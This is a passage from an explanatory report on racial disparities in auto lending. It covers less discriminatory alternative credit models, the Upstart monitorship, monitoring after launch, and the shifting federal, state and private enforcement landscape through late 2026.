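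Performance can be measured as the share of good applicants approved minus the share of bad applicants approved. A perfect model scores 1. Refusing the 400 good applicants closes the gap with the smaller loss in performance, lowering the score to 0.957. Laufer and colleagues prove that any model scoring below 0.957 has an alternative that scores at least as well and has no gap. Real credit models score far lower. One interviewee gave the example of a lender's existing model with a KS of 0.5, where KS is the highest value of this measure over all cutoffs.

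The proof shows that a difference in repayment rates does not by itself force an ordinary model to have a gap. It does not show that a lender could build the alternative, because it assumes that someone knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, but that a lender with full information can find one close to it with a practical amount.

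Their experiments suggest that a simple search achieves more modest results. They drew 100 versions of the same model, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and tested it on another. With random forests trained to predict income, resampling the training data narrowed the gap by about 1 percentage point compared with the average version, and performance improved slightly. With a single decision tree, the gap narrowed by 4.5 points. On a small set of German credit records, no search produced a statistically significant reduction.

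The chosen random forest had the smallest gap on new data only 37 percent of the time. A lender that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, so it would be unfair to treat every such rejection as evidence of discrimination.

All of these measurements are also limited because nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Some of the 80 additional Black applicants in the example may resemble people whom the lender has always refused, and the AUC does not measure the model's accuracy for them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this kind of gap and proposes a formal test of whether any less discriminatory alternative exists. Its definition requires an alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately. The test may find no evidence of an alternative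 because none exists or because the lender has too little data.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

Model B lowers AUC from 0.780 to 0.778, so whether it is a valid alternative depends on how much loss the lender tolerates. A 1 percent tolerance would allow any AUC down to 0.772, but a lender with no tolerance would reject model B. Black and colleagues found lenders at both extremes. One vendor said modelers would argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". Compliance staff can usually only advise, and an executive may decide to accept the legal risk and keep the original model.

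The Upstart monitorship produced the most detailed public record of this dispute. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of education data led to higher prices for graduates of colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. That December, Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that Relman Colfax would test Upstart's model as a neutral monitor.

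Over three years, the monitor found no quantitative evidence of close proxies for race. It did find lower approval rates for Black applicants and an alternative model that would probably have been viable and would have narrowed the gap. Besides accuracy, the monitor required that any alternative it recommended not create significant new disparities for another group, worsen existing ones, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups. These conditions are hard to meet together because a change that helps Black applicants may hurt older applicants or women.

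Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations but rejected its accuracy test. The monitor estimated a likely range for the existing model's performance and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart instead directly measured the difference in performance between the two models.

The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same models. Suppose the lender in the earlier example tests its models on 64,000 past loans, 3,200 of which defaulted. The margin of error for model A's AUC is about 0.01, so its true value probably lies between 0.770 and 0.790. Model B's 0.778 is well inside that range, so the monitor's test would accept model B. But both models scored the same loans, and an unusual batch of borrowers would affect both in much the same way. The lender can therefore measure the difference between them more precisely, and might find that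 model A's lead is between 0.0005 and 0.0035. Under Upstart's approach, model A would count as reliably better.

Upstart's method is better for detecting whether two models differ, but the monitor's argument is stronger on whether the difference matters, because a tiny gap in accuracy can be real without affecting the lender's business. The monitor also noted that a lender may already let a model's performance slip by a set amount, such as 5 percent, before rebuilding it. Such a lender can hardly call a loss of a quarter of a percent unacceptable when the purpose is to narrow a racial gap. But a lender that sells its loans to investors may have more reason to care about small errors, as Upstart argued.

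In the Upstart case, the monitor found that an alternative model predicted default alone almost as well as the existing model. The two sides disagreed about how well the alternative predicted both default and early repayment, which also affect an auto lender's profit. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart, and the two sides ended the monitorship in March 2024 without agreeing.

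Federal agencies have never set a numerical threshold for how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that their joint fair lending procedures have described a valid alternative both as "equally effective" and as "approximately equally effective". It also notes that in the Honda and Toyota markup cases, the CFPB identified alternatives that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. That suggests the agency did not then expect an alternative to preserve all of a lender's revenue.

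### Monitoring after launch

The gap in approval rates between groups can widen after launch even if the model passed every test and no one has changed it. One cause is a change in the approval cutoff. Suppose the lender keeps model A but raises its minimum score from 600 to 620 in a recession. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, the approval rate falls from 72 to about 63 percent for white applicants and from 54 to about 44 percent for Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) drops from 0.75 to 0.70.

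How much an alternative model reduces the gap also depends on repayment rates. When Gillis and colleagues simulated a market in which fewer people repaid, the best alternative in the credit-file example reduced the gap by 4.4 points instead of 10.6. Whether an alternative is worth adopting may therefore change from year to year, so a lender should repeat its search whenever it retrains the model or changes its cutoff.

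Because approval ratios are available immediately and defaults can take years to appear, monthly checks of the ratios can reveal a problem long before the AUC does. But the ratios also depend on which dealers send applications. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of applicants from dealers whose buyers mostly have good credit, and 40 percent from dealers whose buyers mostly do not. In the table, these rates are the same for Black and white buyers and never change.

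| | At launch | More weak-credit dealers join | Weak-credit dealers divert Black buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants, good-credit dealers | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Black applicants, weak-credit dealers | 500 | 1,500 | 100 |
| White applicants, good-credit dealers | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| White applicants, weak-credit dealers | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 60% | 50% | 73% |
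| Approval rate, white applicants | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| AIR | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

In the second column of figures, the ratio worsens although the lender treats each dealer's customers as before. It may even be serving more Black buyers, since it now approves 1,000 instead of 600. In the last column, the ratio looks excellent because the weak-credit dealers now send most of their Black customers to other lenders, possibly at higher rates. Relman Colfax similarly warns that marketing can screen out disadvantaged applicants before the lender's model scores them.

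A lender can tell these cases apart by tracking the number of applications from each group at each dealer, as well as the overall ratio. If one group's applications from a dealer fall suddenly while the dealer is still sending everyone else's, the lender has reason to ask the dealer what changed. The lender can also recalculate this month's ratio using the mix of dealers at launch, which shows whether the model or the mix caused a change.

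### What remains of the duty after July 2026

Under the CFPB's version of Regulation B, an auto lender no longer has to justify a neutral model's unequal effects or adopt a less discriminatory model. According to Venable, the agency told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Any remaining duty to do either would come from state law, which Financial Services Perspectives notes the federal rule does not affect, or from a court ruling that ECOA itself covers disparate impact.

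The first two tests have kept more of their legal importance than the others. Deliberately using a proxy is still illegal, and a record of why a lender chose each input is good evidence that it did not choose any of them for a link to race. If the model uses age, Regulation B also requires the lender to revalidate it periodically. Lenders must also give accurate reasons for a refusal, which is hard to do without knowing what each input contributes.

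Bank regulators have loosened their expectations too. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a wrong or misused model can do. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as tailored to each bank's risks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance.

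The new guidance covers model development, validation and monitoring, but banks will not face supervisory criticism for not following it, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and fixed rules that involve no statistics, so it would cover a lender's boosted trees but probably not its knock-out rules. It does not apply to finance companies outside the banking system, including many carmakers' captives.

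With less outside pressure, lenders may search less often for less discriminatory alternatives. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that it "wouldn't even do this review" without the legal risk, and that it worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Another said their bank often skipped statistical tests for models that used only ordinary credit data, even before the rule changed.

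### Could choosing the fairer model be illegal?

If model B refuses a white applicant whom model A would have approved, the applicant could argue that the lender chose model B because of race. The strongest precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven had discriminated when it threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than minority ones. The city could have defended itself with strong evidence that using the exam results would have made it liable for disparate impact. If the CFPB is right that ECOA includes no such liability, lenders cannot use that defense under federal law.

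A lender accused of intentional discrimination for choosing a less discriminatory model has good answers. The firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano* had already taken the exam and stood to be promoted, but no applicant has a right to be scored by a particular one of several nearly equal models that a lender considered before launch. The chosen model also applies the same formula to every applicant and does not use race. Nor did the lender want to harm white applicants, and under the Supreme Court's test in *Feeney*, the question is whether it acted because of the harm. A challenger would reply that the lender did act because of race, since it chose the model specifically to change how many people of each race it approved.

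The answer may also depend on how the lender built the alternative. Several engineers told Black and colleagues that they were comfortable using race only to compare finished models, and one said that the lender's legal and compliance staff had approved this. Many lenders were warier of using race during training, as a fairness penalty does, although Black and colleagues disagree that this is necessarily disparate treatment. Setting a lower cutoff for Black applicants would be the riskiest approach, because it openly treats people differently by race. Upstart's adjustment for colleges where at least 80 percent of students belong to one racial group falls in between. It compares the earnings of those colleges' graduates with the average for similar colleges, so that the group as a whole is not marked down, but this requires classifying colleges by their students' race.

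Choosing among finished models of nearly equal accuracy is probably legal, but no court has decided the question for credit models. Lenders can avoid much of the uncertainty by starting with changes they could justify without mentioning race. The auto lenders the CFPB examined had kept inputs without checking how much accuracy each one added. Removing inputs that add almost none makes a model easier to monitor and its denials easier to explain, and it may narrow the approval gap.

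## Who examines auto lenders and brings cases now

Lenders test their models and monitor their dealers partly because someone may examine or sue them. No single federal agency oversees both the lender and the dealer in a dealer-arranged loan. The CFPB or a bank regulator examines most of the lenders that set buy rates. The FTC oversees most dealers and can sue them, but does not examine them. By late 2026 both the CFPB and the FTC had given up disparate-impact cases. State attorneys general had meanwhile obtained a $694 million settlement from an auto lender, but their claims did not include discrimination.

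### Who oversees whom

The CFPB examines banks and credit unions with more than $10 billion in assets. Among smaller institutions, the OCC examines national banks, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation examines state banks, and the National Credit Union Administration examines federal credit unions.

The CFPB can also examine finance companies outside the banking system if they are large enough. Its auto finance rule (CFPB, 2015) set the threshold at 10,000 loans, leases and refinancings a year, including contracts that a company buys from dealers.

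Section 1029 of the Dodd-Frank Act exempts most dealers from the CFPB's authority. The exemption covers dealers that routinely assign their contracts to unaffiliated lenders, so it does not cover buy-here-pay-here dealers that keep their contracts. The CFPB can sue these dealers, but it left them out of its size test and does not examine them under that rule.

| Business | Routine federal examiner | Federal agencies that can bring a credit discrimination case |
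|---|---|---|
| Bank or credit union above $10 billion in assets | CFPB | CFPB, Justice Department |
| Smaller bank or credit union | Its own regulator | That regulator, Justice Department |
| Finance company with 10,000 or more loans a year | CFPB | CFPB, FTC, Justice Department |
| Smaller finance company | None | CFPB, FTC, Justice Department |
| Dealer that assigns its contracts | None | FTC, Justice Department |

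States also license many finance companies and dealers, and some examine them. Dealer markup gets the least federal scrutiny, even though it leaves the least documentation. An examiner can see it only in the contracts that one lender bought, which is why the CFPB issued its markup orders of 2013 to 2016 against lenders.

### From an examination to a lawsuit

The CFPB can examine a lender that no one has accused of breaking the law. It chooses lenders by their size and the risk they pose to consumers, then requests documents and data, which for an auto lender might include dealer agreements, model documentation, and a file of applications with buy rates and contract rates. Examiners interview staff, run their own statistical analyses, and read individual loan files.

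If examiners think a lender broke the law, they usually send it their evidence in writing and give it about two weeks to respond. The final report may list "matters requiring attention", which are problems the lender must fix by a set date. These findings are confidential, and the public learns of them only through summaries that leave out the lender's name, such as the CFPB's January 2025 account of auto lenders whose models had a thousand inputs.

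For serious violations, the agency can negotiate a consent order or sue. It can also refer the lender to the Justice Department. Under ECOA, the CFPB and the bank regulators must make a referral when they have reason to believe that a creditor has a pattern or practice of illegally discouraging or denying applications. They may refer other violations. Under that wording, the agency must refer a lender whose model illegally refuses Black applicants, but it can choose whether to refer one for discriminatory markups on approved loans. The Justice Department can then sue or return the matter to the agency to settle.

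The Justice Department would now probably not act on a referral based on disparate impact alone. On June 12, 2026, its Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that ECOA prohibits only intentional discrimination. In 2024, the department and other agencies had warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* that automated systems could discriminate unlawfully through unrepresentative data or inputs that correlate with protected groups.

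### The CFPB in late 2026

The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. It had already reduced supervision and enforcement. In an April 2025 memo, it ruled out cases based only on statistics and told staff to halve the number of examinations and shift attention back to banks. That month it also tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the layoffs.

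The law firm Goodwin (2026) counted 13 public enforcement actions in auto lending in 2022, nine in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025. The three in 2025 recovered $13.1 million, of which $12.8 million came from a CFPB order against Honda's finance company in January, before the new administration took control of the agency. That order concerned inaccurate credit reporting, and the other two actions were Alaska settlements over dealers' fees. In May 2025 the CFPB also ended a 2023 order in which Toyota's finance company had agreed to pay $60 million over add-on products and credit reporting, and waived any alleged noncompliance.

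The CFPB may also examine fewer lenders. In *Defining Larger Participants of the Automobile Financing Market* (2025), it asked for comments on raising the 10,000-loan threshold and estimated coverage under three higher thresholds.

| Annual loans and leases | Finance companies covered | Share of originations | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the 2015 rule) | 63 | 94% | All types |
| 300,000 | 17 | 79% | 12 mainly prime, 5 with some subprime lending |
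| 550,000 | 11 | 66% | 9 prime, 2 with some subprime lending |
| 1,050,000 | 5 | 42% | Captives that focus on prime loans |

The CFPB argues that the current threshold burdens smaller lenders and takes up staff time working out who qualifies. The lowest of the three options supports that view fairly well, since it would drop almost three quarters of the companies but reduce market coverage by only 15 percentage points. The highest would remove every lender that specializes in subprime buyers, the group in which Butler and colleagues found the widest racial gap in loan approvals. The agency asked commenters whether it should set separate thresholds for captives, subprime specialists and buy-here-pay-here companies, which would avoid removing all the subprime specialists.

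The CFPB expected to propose a new threshold in September 2026 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings*, 2026), but its agenda was current only as of January 13 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Even a proposal issued on schedule would need a comment period and a final rule, so the 10,000 threshold very probably still applied in early December 2026.

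The CFPB's leadership and powers could change too. In September 2026, Senate Republicans voted to send the president's latest nominee for director to the full Senate (Law360, *Republicans Move Trump's CFPB Pick Ahead To Full Senate*). House Republicans introduced a bill that would change the agency's funding, rulemaking, supervision and enforcement (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules*, 2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

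### The FTC's dealer cases

Between 2022 and 2024, the FTC brought several cases alleging that dealers charged minority buyers more. In the Napleton case, it alleged that Black customers paid about $190 more in interest than similar white customers, close to the $221 that Lanning's average gap would add to a $30,000 loan. In the Passport case, it alleged differences of $291 for Black customers and $235 for Latino customers. All four complaints in the table also alleged other misconduct, such as charging for add-ons that buyers had not agreed to.

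| Dealer group | Complaint | Discrimination claims | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napleton | March 2022 | ECOA | Settled |
| Passport | October 2022 | ECOA and unfair discrimination | Settled |
| Coulter | August 2024 | ECOA and unfair discrimination | Settled |
| Asbury | August 2024 | ECOA | Asbury fought the case, and the FTC dropped the claim in 2025 |

In 2022 a majority of FTC commissioners began to treat racial price gaps as unfair under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. This theory, called "unfair discrimination," was new. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

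On August 7, 2026, the FTC said in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it will no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims under ECOA. The commission approved the statement 2–0 and also agreed to ease some compliance obligations for Napleton, Passport and one person formerly at Coulter. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, the commission had only two members, both Republicans, because President Trump had fired two Democrats.

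The FTC's argument about Section 5 is strong because the section does not mention discrimination, list protected groups or provide defenses for a business with good reasons for its policy. In Passport and Coulter, the majority also treated the price gap itself as the unfair practice. A dealer could hardly defend itself against that claim, because a gap has no benefits to weigh against the harm. The majority should have named the policy behind the gap, such as letting managers choose the markup, and weighed that policy's benefits. In 2023, a federal court in Texas rejected a nearly identical theory from the CFPB.

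Dropping that theory cost the FTC little, since the ECOA claims in the same complaints covered the same conduct. Dropping disparate impact under ECOA matters much more, and the FTC's reasons for it are weaker in three places:

- The FTC maintains that no appeals court has held that ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but that requires a narrow reading of the Ninth Circuit's 1982 decision.
- It gives little weight to the Federal Reserve's effects test because Congress moved most of the Federal Reserve's authority over ECOA to the CFPB. The authority that stayed behind covers most car dealers, the very businesses in these cases.
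- It argues that racial balancing is the only reliable protection against a disparate-impact claim. For markups this is wrong, because a lower cap or a flat fee can narrow the gap without anyone considering a buyer's race.

The Asbury case shows the practical effect. The FTC dropped its discrimination claim in July 2025, and the commissioners explained that they lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only on a disparate-impact theory. The claims over fees and add-ons went ahead. The FTC also still pursues dealers over prices in general. In November 2026, it announced a settlement with Stream Auto Outlet, a Long Island dealer group accused of deceptive price advertising (FTC, 2026).

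Dealers cannot safely treat the new policy as permanent. By its own terms, it gives no one any rights and does not bind the FTC, and a later commission could withdraw it. Since ECOA allows five years to bring most claims, a loan made in December 2026 could still lead to a case in 2031.

### What states still allow

A state can allow disparate-impact claims under its own law regardless of what federal agencies do. The four states below differ in how they treat neutral lending practices that have unequal effects.

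New Jersey has the clearest rule. In December 2025, its civil rights agency adopted regulations that set out how disparate impact works under the state's discrimination law, including in lending. The mortgage lenders' suit challenges the regulations.

Massachusetts has applied its consumer protection law to an underwriting model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender whose model considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants and that Earnest had sent inaccurate denial notices. An auto lender whose model uses education data could face the same claim in Massachusetts.

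New York has gone furthest on markups. In August 2018, three months after Congress voided the CFPB's bulletin, the state's Department of Financial Services told lenders they could be liable under New York's fair lending law for disparities caused by dealer markup. The department has since reached markup settlements with three small lenders, Adirondack Trust and Chemung Canal in 2021 and Rhinebeck Bank in 2022, but its position applies to any lender it supervises. A separate New York law, signed in December 2025, lets the attorney general sue over unfair and abusive practices, which according to Goodwin include steering borrowers into more expensive loans.

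California law gives car buyers weaker grounds for a discrimination claim. Its main civil rights law for businesses, the Unruh Act, generally requires intentional discrimination, as the state's supreme court held in 1991. The state has concentrated on disclosure instead. Its Combating Auto Retail Scams Act, in effect since October 2026, bans dealers from misrepresenting prices and financing terms, requires them to disclose the total price, and gives buyers of certain used cars three days to cancel.

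### Colorado and the federal challenge to state AI laws

Colorado instead regulated the model. Its AI law, signed in May 2024, covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including lending. The 2024 text required a lender using such a system to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, defined to include both differential treatment and differential impact. The lender also had to assess the system every year, give refused applicants the principal reasons, and let them correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. Banks could be exempt if their examiners already applied equivalent standards. Only the attorney general could enforce the law.

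In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start date from February 1, 2026, to June 30, 2026. Polis had been asking lawmakers to narrow the law since the day he signed it, so this description applies only to the text as of August 2025.

The federal government has tried to override laws like this one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's for criticism. *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, from the media advocacy group Free Press, links the FTC's August statement to an earlier proposal that the group says would discourage AI companies from correcting bias.

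An executive order cannot override a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. Even if it succeeds, the effect on car loans might be limited, because a ruling against AI laws would not obviously affect general discrimination laws like New Jersey's. Those laws apply equally whether a decision comes from a boosted-tree model, a scorecard or a finance manager.

### The Credit Acceptance settlement

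The most expensive recent case involved a lender's scoring system but no claim of discrimination. Credit Acceptance is one of the country's largest subprime auto lenders. On September 17, 2026, it settled with 40 states and Washington, D.C. The terms come from Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement with Subprime Auto Lender* (2026):

| | Amount |
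|---|---|
| Cash for borrowers | $60 million |
| Debt forgiven, cars already repossessed | $388 million |
| Debt forgiven, borrowers who still have their cars | $246 million |
| Total for borrowers | $694 million |
| Additional payment to the states | $15 million |

Credit Acceptance scored each loan by forecasting the percentage it would collect from all sources. The states alleged that it made loans it knew or should have known buyers could not afford, and that in some cases it expected to collect less than the amount borrowed. Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026) gives the example of a mother of two who earned $950 a month and got a loan with payments of $260. The company collected $8,400 from her, and her car was repossessed twice.

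A lender can profit from a loan it expects to fail if it buys the contract cheaply enough. Suppose a buyer borrows $15,000 at 22 percent over 66 months, for total payments of about $26,000. A score of 55 percent means the lender expects to collect 55 percent of that, or $14,300, which is less than the amount borrowed. If it paid the dealer $9,500 for the contract, it would still expect to make $4,800 before its costs. Consumer Federation of America (2024), which supported an earlier suit by the CFPB and New York, says the suit alleged that the company's algorithm was designed to let it profit despite high rates of delinquency and repossession.

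The states also alleged that the company's pay structure and weak oversight led dealers to pack contracts with service plans and insurance-like products. Some buyers did not know they were buying these, and others believed they had to. Low income is not a prohibited basis under ECOA, and none of the claims the Illinois attorney general lists involves race, national origin or another prohibited basis.

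Testing the model for accuracy would not have revealed this problem, because the alleged harm came from how the company used the model's forecasts. These buyers also would not have learned of it from an adverse action notice, because the company approved them.

The settlement addresses that gap for some future buyers. Credit Acceptance must disclose the risk of default and the value of the car before the buyer signs. It must forgive 95 percent of the debt on certain risky loans that fail quickly. For seven years, it must limit car prices for certain customers to 109 percent of retail book value, and it must stop dealers from raising prices because of a buyer's credit. If minority buyers are overrepresented among these customers, those terms could narrow racial gaps in what buyers pay without anyone estimating buyers' race.

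The settlement's $694 million total probably overstates its cost to Credit Acceptance, which denied wrongdoing. More than nine tenths of it is forgiven debt, much of which the company might never have collected. The forgiven debt averages up to about $11,500 for each of the 55,000 or more borrowers who receive it. The CFPB sued the company jointly with New York in 2023 but withdrew in April 2025 and took no part in the settlement.

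### Private suits

Buyers can sue under ECOA without an agency's agreement. A successful plaintiff can recover actual losses, attorney's fees, and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But a buyer who paid an extra 50 basis points on a six-year, $30,000 loan lost about $530, and probably never saw the buy rate that would have revealed the markup.

A class action can spread the cost of finding out. Those that began in 1998 gave plaintiffs the lenders' records, which is how Cohen could measure markups at all. Three things now make such cases harder. Many car contracts require buyers to settle disputes in private arbitration, one by one. (Dealers have better protection in their own contracts, because a 2002 federal law bars carmakers from forcing arbitration on them.)

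Courts have also become stricter about which plaintiffs can sue together. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class of women who challenged local managers' discretion over pay and promotion, because the managers' separate decisions did not raise a common question. In 2013 two federal appeals courts applied that reasoning to mortgage borrowers who challenged lenders' discretionary pricing. Car buyers whose loans were marked up by hundreds of different finance managers would face the same objection, though they could answer that one lender's written policy and cap governed every markup.

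The dispute over whether ECOA covers disparate impact is the remaining obstacle. If it does not, a class would have to prove intent, which usually differs from one manager to the next. ECOA also limits punitive damages for a whole class to $500,000 or 1 percent of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less. For 20,000 buyers, that is at most $25 each. The class could still recover its actual losses, which would total $10.6 million at $530 each.
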